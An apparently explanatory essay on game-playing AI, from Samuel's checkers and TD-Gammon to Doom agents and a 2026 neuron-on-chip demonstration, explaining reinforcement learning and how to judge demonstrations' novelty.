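# Machine-learning agents that played Doom and similar games, and why such demonstrations are received as revolutions

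## What a game-playing demonstration shows, and the terms needed to judge one

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s, first for board games and later for video games, partly because games have clear rules and a score, and programs can easily practice them many times. Doom, a first-person shooter from 1993, is now a common test. The player controls a soldier and sees through his eyes, walking through corridors, collecting weapons and ammunition, and shooting demons before they kill him.

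In February 2026 the Australian company Cortical Labs posted a video in which about 200,000 living human neurons, grown on a silicon chip, controlled the soldier in Doom. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported that he wandered, fired clumsily and often died, but suggested that the demonstration "could mark a genuine inflection point". RocaNews' *Brain Cells Play Doom* (2026) used the heading "Biological Breakthrough". Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, spoke of "a major milestone", which the blog post *Living Human Brain Cells Play DOOM on a CL1* (2026) quoted from Popular Science. In June, Marks (2026), in *Australian Researchers Teach Disembodied Human Brain Cells to Play Doom*, was still writing of "a striking scientific milestone" on an Australian radio station's website.

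Software had learned to play Doom from the screen image ten years earlier. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) presented a research version of the game and agents trained in it. Competitions followed in 2016 and 2017 for bots given only the screen image, and *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) concluded that learning could produce capable players, though none could yet compete with humans. A machine could therefore play Doom without living neurons. Either the reporters of 2026 misjudged the novelty, or something other than the playing was new. To tell which, a reader needs a few terms and some idea of how these systems learn.

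### How a program comes to play

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. A policy can be a short table or a very long computation, and it can arise in several ways.

A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer has written by hand, such as "if an enemy is in range and ammunition remains, fire". Many scripted bots read the game's internal data instead of the image on the screen. Kempka and colleagues point out that learning agents in earlier research on shooters also received such data, including the positions of walls, enemies and items, which human players usually cannot access.

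A program can also learn to play by imitating people. It trains on recorded play, in which each screen is paired with the key the person pressed, and adjusts itself until it predicts the keys well. This is supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto write that the main weakness of such methods for interactive tasks is that it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of every situation the agent will face. Recordings of expert players, for instance, contain few examples of getting out of a corner, because experts rarely back into one.

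In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error rather than from examples. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it has to discover which actions bring the most reward in total. The designer decides what earns reward. Reward often arrives late, which makes it hard to tell which actions led to it. A kill, for example, may depend on a turn the agent made many steps earlier. The agent also has to balance repeating what has worked against trying other actions, because it will miss better actions if it never experiments and waste much of its time on worse ones if it experiments constantly.

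Most of the methods that Sutton and Barto treat deal with delay by estimating values. The value of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards. Finding a box of ammunition may earn nothing by itself and still have a high value, because kills tend to follow. The agent starts with poor estimates and corrects them as it plays, using a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

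error = reward + γ·V(next state) − V(state)

Here V is the current estimate of value, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is the difference between the agent's estimate before a step and a better-informed estimate after it.

For example, in the simplest Doom task of Kempka and colleagues, the agent stands at one wall of a room, and a motionless monster stands somewhere along the opposite wall. The agent can step left, step right or shoot. It gains 101 points for a kill and loses 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action, and γ is 0.99. If the agent currently values having the monster off to the left at 60 and straight ahead at 90 (both figures are invented), and it steps left to face the monster, the error is −1 + 0.99 × 90 − 60 = 28.1. The first estimate was too low, so the agent raises it by a fraction of the error. With a fraction of one tenth,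 60 becomes 62.81.

Next the agent shoots. If it hits, the reward is 101 − 1 = 100 and the round ends. The value of a finished round is zero by definition, so the error is 100 − 90 = 10. If it misses, the monster is still straight ahead and the error is −6 + 0.99 × 90 − 90 = −6.9.

Counted from the start, the successful round was worth −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98 points, 38 more than the estimate of 60. The two errors add up to the same amount when the later one is discounted: 28.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 38. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, derives this as a general identity, which holds as long as the estimates stay fixed during the round. The method splits one large error at the end into smaller corrections along the way, each of which the agent can make immediately. The chapter compares this to a driver stuck in traffic, who can revise the expected journey time before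 arriving home.

A neural network computes the estimate from the image, because Doom rarely shows the same screen twice and a table of values would be useless. The network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to reduce the error.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network gives each action a probability, perhaps 30 per cent for shooting, and the program picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Once the outcome is known, training adjusts the network's numbers slightly so that, in similar situations, the actions taken become more probable if the outcome was good and less probable if it was bad. Many of these adjustments are mistaken, because an agent can win despite a foolish shot, and training then makes such shots more probable. Over thousands of games, however, foolish shots occur more often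 in defeats, and the mistakes tend to cancel out. Actor-critic methods combine both ideas by having one part of the system choose actions and another estimate values. The temporal-difference error can then measure whether an action turned out better than expected.

### Experiments and demonstrations

The designers of a training run may not know whether it will fail until it ends, but a published video of the trained agent shows a result that is already known. *Discovery experiments and demonstration experiments* (Berry and Popescu, 2023) makes a similar distinction in physics. Nobody knows the result of a discovery experiment beforehand, whereas an established theory already predicts the result of a demonstration experiment. If that prediction fails, the physicists conclude that they did something wrong and repeat the work until it comes out right. Berry and Popescu value demonstrations,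 which are often difficult and often lead to new technology.

The distinction fits game-playing agents only loosely, since no theory guarantees that a given network will learn Doom. But the makers of a video also try until something works and then choose what to show. Their video is good evidence that the thing happened at least once. It is weak evidence of how often it happens, and weaker still of which component deserves the credit. A single project can contain both kinds of work. Kempka and colleagues wanted to demonstrate that their platform was usable, but they also tried fifteen settings for how many frames an agent should skip between decisions, without knowing which would do best. (It was four.)

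A public demonstration can also seem as authoritative as a test. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch discuss a crash that Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board staged for the cameras. A diesel train hit a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel at a hundred miles an hour, and immediately afterwards the board's Sir Walter Marshall told viewers that the test had shown the flasks were safe. Millions of people saw the crash, but few could have judged whether it was the kind of accident that mattered for safety.

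Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, considered the same problem from the exhibitor's side in *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos* (1975). He listed five things a demonstration can do: support a claim about what a system can do, explain how it works, show off the quality of the research group, entertain, and educate the visitor in the field. Only the first concerns evidence, and a single demonstration usually does several of these at once. Newell also classified the ways to fake a demonstration: replaying stored output as if it were live, running a live program that does nothing a printout could not have shown, and building a partly artificial environment so that the component of interest can run at all. He did not consider all of these illegitimate, but he wanted the demonstration itself to disclose them.

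Newell remarked that most visitors do not know the field in detail, so they cannot tell whether to be impressed. He made it the exhibitor's job to tell them how the system compares with the state of the art.

### Five questions to put to every case

Exhibitors often neglect that job, and the viewer then has to do it. Five questions cover most of it.

1. What did the system receive as input? A human player gets a picture and sound. A program may get the picture, a list of enemies with their coordinates, or something in between: the research version of Doom can also supply the distance to each point in the picture and the exact figures for health and ammunition. An agent that starts from coordinates has skipped the problem of seeing.

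2. Which parts did the system learn, and which did people write? Even a learning agent depends on a reward, a set of permitted actions and a map that somebody chose. Designers often add reward shaping, meaning extra points for intermediate steps such as picking up a medical kit. The usual check is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes one component or replaces its output with noise and looks at whether play gets worse. The programmer of the neuron system built in switches for this purpose, as Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, reported. Newell raised an awkward case here, that of a system in which people do part of the work at first and gradually hand it over to the machine. At what point can its makers call it operational?

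3. What did its makers compare it with? A score means little without a baseline, a simpler method on the same task. In one of the 2016 Doom tasks an agent that stood still scored 284 points out of a possible 2,100, so a score of 300 would have been no achievement. The neurons played better than a player firing at random, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*. That is a low bar, though a necessary one.

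4. Under what conditions did it meet people, if it met any? The number of matches matters, and so do the opponents' skill, their chance to practise against the machine, and the speed at which each side could see and react. The research version of Doom has a mode in which the game waits until the agent has decided. In its real-time mode the game runs at 35 frames per second, and a slow agent misses some of them. Results from the first mode do not carry over automatically to a live match.

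5. What could earlier systems already do? A video cannot answer this, and it is the question that news reports most easily leave out. Kempka and colleagues did answer it. They listed earlier research on shooters and stated that, apart from one study of Minecraft, they knew of none that had developed bots for first-person games from raw images.

### The ways in which a result can be new

The fifth question seldom has a yes-or-no answer, because a system can be new in one respect and old in others. The task may be new, as when researchers apply a method that has mastered flat arcade games to a world of corridors. The method may be new if it uses a different learning rule or network design. The input may be new if an agent needs only the screen image where its predecessors needed coordinates. A result can also be new in generality, when one program with one set of settings learns many games,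 or in efficiency, when an agent reaches a familiar standard with less practice, computing or electricity. Finally, the system may be made of a new physical material.

The first Doom agents had a new task and new input, but their method was hardly new. Kempka and colleagues took the learning procedure, with small changes, from earlier work on Atari games. The neurons seem almost the reverse case. They were a highly unusual player of Doom, but software had first played the game ten years earlier, and Kagan himself said the neurons played like a beginner who had never seen a computer. Scientific American also reported that researchers hope for large energy savings, which a video of the game cannot demonstrate.

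This partly explains the headlines. In "Brain cells play Doom", only the brain cells are new, but a reader who does not know the history cannot tell that and may well take the playing for the breakthrough.

### Why Doom, and what it means to run it

Kempka and colleagues compared seven shooters and chose Doom largely for its practical advantages. They rejected Half-Life 2 because its code is proprietary, Quake III because it had no scripting, and a more recent Unreal Tournament because it needed too powerful a computer. Doom's source code was open, and the game took up 40 megabytes and could run without a graphics card. At low resolution, a single processor core produced nearly 7,000 frames per second, about 200 times the speed of normal play. That speed matters a great deal for an agent that needs many thousands of rounds of practice. They also considered brand recognition, measured in Google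 results, and Doom ranked first with 31.5 million, against 18.7 million for Half-Life.

Much of that fame now comes from a joke. Hobbyists get Doom to run on unsuitable devices for fun, and "will it run Doom?" has become a stock response to any new hardware. *Doom na lodówce to przeżytek* (roughly, "Doom on a fridge is old hat"; Łysoń, 2026) introduced the neurons to Polish readers as the next in this series of devices. After Cortical Labs' earlier work with the simpler game Pong, Alon Loeffler, one of its scientists, recalled, "The Internet always asks, 'Can it play Doom?'"

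The joke, however, is about running Doom, which is different from playing it. To run Doom, a device has to execute the game's code, which tracks where every monster stands, works out the damage from each shot and computes the next picture. To display Doom, a device only has to show the pictures, which another machine may have computed. Playing Doom means choosing the actions. A fridge with a suitable processor can run the game with nobody playing, and the research version lets an agent play while the game runs on a server with no screen attached.

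The title of TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) confuses two of these feats. According to Buntz, the game's logic ran on a separate conventional system, which sent electrical stimulation commands to the chip and received counts of the neurons' spikes. The neurons did not run Doom or display it, and how much they contributed to playing it depends on what the software around them did.

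## Programs that taught themselves checkers and backgammon, 1956 to 1998

Sixty years before the first Doom agents, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, appeared on television with a checkers program that could learn. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a backgammon program that came close to the best players in the world. Both programs learned by playing against themselves. They were given the exact position of every piece, so they didn't have to interpret a picture. Magazines later called Samuel's program unbeatable, though it was a much weaker player than Tesauro's. Few people outside backgammon and computer science noticed Tesauro's program.

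### How Samuel's program played and learned

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), explained that the program chose its moves by looking ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × piece advantage + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × control of the center + …

Each term measured a difference between the two sides, and its weight w set how much that difference counted. A king was worth one and a half ordinary pieces.

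The program chose each move on the assumption that the opponent would pick the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose, with invented figures, that one move allows replies leading to scores of +8 or −4, and another allows replies leading to +3 or +2. The first move is worth −4 and the second +2, so the program plays the second. It looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and up to twenty while captures were pending. Little of this was new, and Samuel credited the general method to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess and compared his basic program to one that Christopher Strachey had described in 1952.

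The learning was new, and Samuel tried two kinds. In rote learning, the program saved positions from its games with the scores it had computed by looking ahead. If a later three-move search ended on a saved position, the saved score already accounted for three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Early on, a program with two kings against one found a win down every path, and nothing in the scores favoured the shortest. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly for every move of distance, much as γ does in the temporal-difference formula. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel called it a better-than-average novice, "but definitely not" an expert, and estimated that a better middle game would take at least twenty times as many positions.

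The second kind of learning adjusted the weights. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its scoring formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a formula that had stopped improving.

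Alpha's corrections came from a quantity that Samuel called delta. If Alpha scored its last position at 4 and looking ahead from the current position gives 10, delta is +6. The earlier score was then probably too low, and the terms that favored Alpha should get more weight. Delta is the temporal-difference error with no reward and γ equal to 1. Alpha set its weights from a running record of how often each term's sign agreed with the sign of delta, rather than applying each correction directly.

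A formula that gave every position the same score would always have a delta of zero but be useless. Samuel noticed this danger (his example was a program that counted the squares on the board) and prevented it by fixing the value of piece advantage himself. He also wrote the list of 38 other terms, from which the program used 16 at a time. The program learned which terms mattered and by how much, but it could not generate new ones, and Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

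Midway through the first test, which ran for 28 games, fairly good amateurs who played the program called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel reported that by the end it was approaching better-than-average play, although Alpha lost five of the last seven games to Beta. Games between two versions of the same program are a poor measure of strength, because both improve. The program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

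### The share price and the Nealey game

Samuel thought checkers very suitable for demonstrating machine learning "to the unbelieving". His program was first shown on television on 24 February 1956. In the best-known story about the public showing, IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged for shareholders to see the program and predicted that the share price would rise by fifteen points, and it did. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces the story from *One Jump Ahead* (1997) by Jonathan Schaeffer, who built the later checkers program Chinook. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* tells it in almost the same words, down to the closing "It did", so the two accounts probably share an origin. Neither gives the price before and after, the dates, or any reason to think that checkers caused the rise, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how investors reacted.

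Samuel's program played its famous game in 1962. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were compiling *Computers and Thought*, an early collection of research on artificial intelligence, and wanted an appendix showing the program's best game. Samuel needed a strong opponent, so he chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. The program won, and IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players.

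Schaeffer found that Nealey was not yet state champion in 1962. He won the title in 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. He also did not play in the main national events. The game was poor from move 16, when Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, giving the program a king. According to Chinook, the position had been a draw until then, and a search eleven moves deep was enough to find the forced loss. At move 25 the program made a serious mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed it. Samuel's published notes describe the program's move as a masterstroke. Nealey afterwards wrote that the machine had played the ending perfectly and that no human had given him such competition since 1954.

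Schaeffer had a stake in the question, because the belief that Samuel had solved checkers hindered his own work. But his verdict on the moves rests on computer search, which others can repeat, and the program's later results agree with it. Nealey won a six-game rematch by mail with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Samuel himself acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that it was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

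The reputation of Samuel's program grew anyway. John Pfeiffer's 1962 book *The Thinking Machine* included a photograph of Samuel watching the computer about to win and type "Sorry, you lose." Schaeffer describes public alarm that year but quotes no headlines from it, and his dated examples are later. In 1979, *Omni* said that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years before, and a popular book on the brain called an improved version of Samuel's program "virtually unbeatable".

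### Tesauro's backgammon programs

In backgammon, two players race their pieces, called checkers, around a track according to dice rolls. A player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start, or build a wall that the enemy cannot pass. There are 21 possible dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so every additional move of look-ahead in Samuel's kind of search multiplies the computation by several hundred.

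Hans Berliner's hand-designed program BKG 9.8 had already beaten the world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in a 1979 exhibition match, as Berliner relates in *Backgammon AI*. A match to seven points depends heavily on the dice, and later assessments rated BKG well below the best human players.

Tesauro's first successful program, Neurogammon, learned by imitation. He trained its neural networks on moves from expert games and gave them hand-made features, which are numbers that encode ideas experts use. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that the program had five wins and no losses in London, which made it the first learning program to win a tournament.

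TD-Gammon had no teacher. As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explained, the network took a description of the board and passed it through a layer of "hidden" units. Each unit added up its weighted inputs and squeezed the total into the range from 0 to 1. The network's outputs estimated how likely each side was to win, and whether the win would count double. To choose a move, the program scored the position after every legal move and took the best, for both sides. After each move it changed the weights w by this rule:

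change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Y is the network's estimate, so the first bracket is the temporal-difference error. There is no reward until the game ends, when the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. ∇Yₖ is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate made at move k, and α keeps each change small. The factor λ spreads the correction over earlier moves. Tesauro used 0.7 in his first experiments, so the estimate one move back received 70 per cent of the correction, the one before it 49 per cent, and the one ten moves back about 3 per cent.

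The networks started with random weights, so their early play was random. A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves, but these early games often ran to hundreds or thousands. Tesauro wrote in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that he had not expected useful results. Yet a network with 40 hidden units and no hand-made features learned to beat Gammontool, a typical commercial program, in 66 per cent of games. Its training took 200,000 games, or two weeks on a workstation. The best network he trained on expert examples with the same input won 59 per cent. The self-taught network exactly matched Neurogammon over 10,000 games.

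The network's estimates were often wrong by about ten percentage points, while good and bad moves typically differed by one point or less. It still ranked the positions a player could reach with one roll correctly, because those positions are very similar and its errors were about the same for all of them.

To go further, Tesauro added Neurogammon's features. A larger network trained on more than 300,000 games beat Neurogammon nearly 60 per cent of the time and won 13 of 31 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. An exact equal of Robertie would do that badly or worse about one time in four, so the match could not show much of a difference between them. The later results were these:

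| Version | Opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | leading players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | lost by 1 point |

Version 2.0 of TD-Gammon also looked ahead a little when choosing moves. According to Kris Yotam's wiki page *TD-Gammon*, version 2.1 had trained on 1.5 million games, and a world champion beat the program by only 8 points over 100 games in 1998.

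The network that started from scratch reached Neurogammon's level, while the one that competed with experts also used features that people had designed. Tech Monitor conflated the two when it reported that the program had learned to beat experts "from scratch".

The clearest evidence of TD-Gammon's quality is that experts adopted one of its opening plays. For some thirty years they had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker to an exposed but valuable point, a play called slotting. TD-Gammon preferred to split the two checkers at the back. To compare the plays, it finished the game thousands of times from each position with different dice, a procedure called a rollout, and splitting did better. Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players tried splitting and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from competition. Because TD-Gammon played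 out these games itself, the rollouts could have repeated its own mistakes, but *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) notes that later rollouts have confirmed the choice.

### Was it the method or the game?

In 1996 Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University asked whether temporal-difference learning deserved the credit. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, describe the full experiment. They took a network much like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, and set every weight to zero. Then they repeated three steps:

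1. Copy the current champion and add small random changes to the copy's weights.
2. Play champion and copy against each other in pairs of games with the same dice, swapping sides.
3. If the copy wins clearly, at first three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's.

This is hill-climbing, one of the crudest learning methods. It uses no value estimates and no error signal within a game. After 100,000 rounds the champion won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, and their best players reached about 45 per cent. When they repeated the run ten times with the same settings, only one player was competitive. They had been raising the standard for a clear win at fixed times. When they instead raised it according to how often challengers succeeded, all ten runs worked.

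Pollack and Blair believed that their network was about as good as the version of Tesauro's that had no hand-made features. *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, their 1996 paper, had called his learning method "non-essential"; two years later they granted that it gave some advantage. They credited the success mostly to self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and to backgammon itself. When their network played itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent until the opposing pieces had passed each other. Nearly every move therefore offered something to learn, whereas in many other games an early blunder settles the result.

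Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied by testing his old networks against Pubeval, which nobody had done. The network with 20 hidden units won 56 per cent of its games and the one with 40 won 60 per cent. He estimated that the gap between 56 per cent and the 40–45 per cent reached by hill-climbing was worth roughly 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He also repeated the hill-climbing and reached 41 per cent. The weights stayed so small that the network in effect computed a weighted sum, like Samuel's formula. Such a sum has to give each point on the board a fixed value, but in backgammon that value depends on where the other checkers are.

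Tesauro was plainly right about playing strength, but his own 1995 account is consistent with part of Pollack and Blair's argument. His networks, too, first learned something close to a weighted sum, within a few thousand games, and this alone played better than typical human beginners. Hill-climbing apparently got no further than this. Most likely, the nature of backgammon and self-play can bring even a crude method to decent play, and temporal-difference learning supplied much of the remaining strength. It is less certain that only temporal-difference learning could have done so. The abstract of *GP-Gammon* (2005) reports that a program bred by artificial evolution won 58 per cent against Pubeval.

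Pollack and Blair advised that anyone who has found a task and an input format that suit a learning method should also run the weakest possible method on them, to see how much of the success remains. This advice holds however the dispute about strength is resolved.

### Why other games took longer

To learn how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to backgammon itself, researchers had to try the method in other games, not just change it within backgammon. The early results favored the view that backgammon was special. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* found no success close to TD-Gammon's in any other game. Work on chess and Go had been encouraging, and an Othello program had beaten a fairly strong conventional one, but no program had come near the level of the best humans.

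Tesauro had foreseen some of the difficulties. Dice push a backgammon program into positions it would never choose. In chess or Go, a program that plays itself can repeat a narrow range of games and learn a bad strategy that happens to work against itself. Random play in backgammon always ends eventually, but in some other games it can continue forever, leaving the program no result to learn from. The chance of winning in backgammon also changes gradually as the pieces move, which makes it easier for a network to estimate. In chess the value of a piece depends so much on the others that a weighted sum of piece positions might play worse than a beginner, so the network would lack a useful first stage of learning. *TDLeaf(lambda)* (1999) added that the original TD-Gammon could trouble strong human players while looking only one move ahead, and that doing the same with a small network would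 be much harder in chess, Othello or Go.

*Learning to Play* (2026) records that researchers believed for some time that backgammon was a special case. That belief was reasonable given the evidence of the 1990s, which revealed little about what larger networks might do, but deep Q-learning on Atari games later weakened it. The advance in backgammon lasted. Justin Boyan confirmed Tesauro's results in a 1992 thesis, and several other programmers had done the same by 2002, according to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002). Self-play has not replaced every other method, however. *PureTD* (2026) mentions a program released in July 2026 that learns from positions scored by an older engine, because its earlier self-play networks had stopped improving.

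Specialists recognised TD-Gammon's importance at once. Kit Woolsey, then among the world's top players, told Tesauro that the program's judgment of positions was "far better than mine" and called it a smart machine that learned much as people do. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the program's developers insisted that it did not think in the human sense. *Leveling the Playing Field* found little discussion of TD-Gammon in the general press from the time of its release. Samuel's reputation was still affecting checkers research. In 1992, the year TD-Gammon first played in public, Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his proposal to work on checkers. By Schaeffer's account, the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

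## First-person shooter bots before deep learning

Between about 2000 and 2014, researchers built bots for first-person shooters that predicted where an opponent would go, copied an expert's habits, worked out team tactics and, in one case, aimed using the screen image. Players in these games see only what is in front of them and all move at once, whereas a backgammon program receives the whole position and its opponent waits while it computes. Later accounts of game-playing AI mostly leave these bots out.

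### Bots written by hand

*An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Algorithms Applied to Modeling Player Behavior* (Geisler, 2002) describes the enemies in the early shooters Wolfenstein, Doom and Quake as fodder that walks towards the player, firing, until it dies. Later games used finite-state machines, in which a bot is always in one of a few modes, such as attacking or fleeing, and hand-written rules switch it between them. By 2000 the bots in Quake III and Unreal Tournament collected health packs, circled an opponent while shooting and dodged in and out of doorways.

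Standard bots did not need images to play. Bots for Quake II normally run on the server, the program that keeps track of the match. *Neuro-Visual Control in the Quake II Environment* (Parker and Bryant, 2012) explains that these bots have full access to the game's data and never draw a screen. Many games also gave bots a network of points laid over the map, which marked where they could walk and hide. Geisler noted that without that help, a standard bot cannot detect that walking forward will take it into a wall.

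Hand-written rules can even get a program through Doom. AutoDoom, by a hobbyist known as Printz, is a bot built into a version of the game's code, and it plays the ordinary levels against the monsters. In the forum thread *A Bot That Plays Doom*, Aqfaq wrote that it did some things much more effectively than a human but seemed obsessive-compulsive. Another member asked whether this referred to its apparent love of one teleporter pad, and a third observed that it at least beat part of the game. AutoDoom learned nothing, so a program can finish a Doom level without having learned to play.

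### A bot that predicted its opponent

John Laird of the University of Michigan wanted a bot that anticipated its enemy's actions, as good human players do. His paper *It Knows What You're Going To Do* quotes the Quake champion Dennis Fong, who would fire a rocket at a doorway two seconds before his opponent came round the corner. A programmer could write an ambush for one door on one map, but would have to write another for every other door.

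Laird's Quakebot ran on Soar, a system for making decisions with if-then rules that he had developed with Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. The bot had 715 rules before he added prediction. He tried to give it roughly what a person would perceive: unobstructed objects in its field of view, nearby sounds, and its own health and weapons. Walls were a problem because the game stores them as many separate polygons, so the bot measured distances to them and built its own map. This method worked only on flat levels made of rectangular rooms and corridors.

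Suppose the bot sees a distant enemy, facing away, who is heading for a health item in a dead-end room to the north. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It makes an internal copy of the enemy's situation, using the enemy's position, health, armour and weapon.
2. It applies its own tactical rules to that copy. They select the health item, and then, since the room has only one exit, a walk back the way the enemy came.
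3. After each simulated move, it compares how many rooms the enemy must enter to reach the predicted place with how many it must enter itself.
4. Once it finds a room that it can reach first, it stops predicting and waits beside the door.

If the far room had three doors, the rules would not strongly favor any one exit, and the bot would abandon the prediction. These steps required only 34 new rules, none tied to a particular map.

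The Quakebot did learn in one narrow sense. A prediction could take several seconds, so Soar saved the result as a new rule, such as one predicting that an enemy in room 11 with full health and a basic weapon will go through door 7 into room 3. This resembles Samuel's rote learning, which also stored the results of earlier computation. Geisler wrote that Laird's system involved no learning, which is true of the tactics, since people wrote all of them, but not of the saved rules. Laird gave no match scores, so it is unknown how much prediction improved the bot's play. He called the work "a bit of a rehash" from the standpoint of AI research.

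### Copying human players

Geisler's own approach, in a master's thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was to learn the rules from an expert player. Geisler recorded the expert playing Soldier of Fortune 2 for 50 minutes on a map with thirteen bots. Each example had twelve numbers from the game's internal data, including the player's health, the number of enemies in each of four directions and the distance to the goal. From these, the learner had to predict four choices the expert made a moment later, each with two options: whether to speed up, which way to move, which way to face, and whether to jump.

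A neural network trained on 5,000 examples got the player's direction of movement wrong 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. But the network's twelve inputs included the player's current direction, and it was predicting only 50 milliseconds ahead. Repeating the current direction would have been a much tougher baseline, and Geisler did not report it.

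The network did worse at predicting when the expert would jump. It was wrong 14 per cent of the time, while a program that never jumped would have been wrong about 3 per cent of the time, because the expert seldom jumped. Geisler then tried boosting, which trains a series of networks, each with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. The boosted networks correctly predicted 95 of the expert's 100 jumps but also predicted 495 jumps that the expert had not made. Geisler argued that extra jumps do a bot little harm. That may be true, but it is a different standard from how closely the bot copies the player.

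The test measured agreement with the expert, not success in the game. During play, the bot still relied on hand-written rules to choose the weapon, time reloads and turn "move forward" into a path.

Bauckhage, Thurau and their colleagues trained bots on recordings of people playing Quake II. According to Parker and Bryant's summary, Bauckhage's group used separate networks for aiming, movement in combat and navigation, and supplied them with distances and enemy coordinates. Thurau's group imitated players' routes, using an algorithm that spreads reference points over the places where the players had been. In Quake III, Priesterjahn and colleagues went beyond imitation and trained agents that defeated the game's own bots. These agents received their surroundings as a grid of squares, also taken from the game's data.

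### Learning team tactics by trial and error

The clearest success with reinforcement learning was a program described in *RETALIATE* (Smith, Lee-Urban and Muñoz-Avila, 2007). It learned where to send each of three bots in the "domination" version of Unreal Tournament, in which a team scores points by holding certain locations on the map and takes a location by touching it. Ordinary scripts handled aiming, dodging and pathfinding.

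This made the problem tiny. Each of three locations belongs to one team, the other team or nobody, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 situations. Each of three bots can go to any of the three locations, which gives 27 possible orders. The program kept a table with one number, Q, for every combination of situation and order, or 729 numbers in all. Q estimates how much reward will follow from giving that order in that situation. After each order, the program corrected its estimate:

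Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the order, and s′ is the resulting situation. The bracketed term is again the temporal-difference error, except that the value of the next situation is now the highest Q among the orders available there. This method is called Q-learning. The reward R was the change in the team's lead, measured in locations held.

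All the numbers in the table started at 100, with α at 0.2 and γ at 1. Suppose the team holds one location and the enemy two, and an order reverses this. The lead goes from −1 to +1, so R is 2, and the order's number rises to 100 + 0.2 × (2 + 100 − 100) = 100.4. That is now the highest number in the table for that situation, so the program will give the same order again nine times out of ten or slightly more often. The rest of the time it tries an order at random.

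A game to 50 points involved about 150 orders, which was usually enough for the learner to win. Smith and colleagues ran five series of ten games, rotating through three hand-written opponents: one whose bots did not coordinate, one that assigned each bot a location to guard, and one that tried to retake whatever it lost. The learner won 47 of the 50 games. Because the individual bots were identical on both sides, the advantage must have come from the orders.

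HTNbots, a planning program, had beaten all three of those opponents. The learner was practically even with it in the first game and began to pull ahead early in the second. They played only five such pairs of games, all on one map. The paper attributed the learner's quick adaptation to the unusual choice of γ = 1, but according to notes added after publication, the method would adapt whatever the value of γ.

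This program often needed only one game to learn, compared with hundreds of thousands for TD-Gammon. It learned this quickly because its designers had reduced a three-dimensional battle to three symbols. The same table would be useless for an agent that received screen images.

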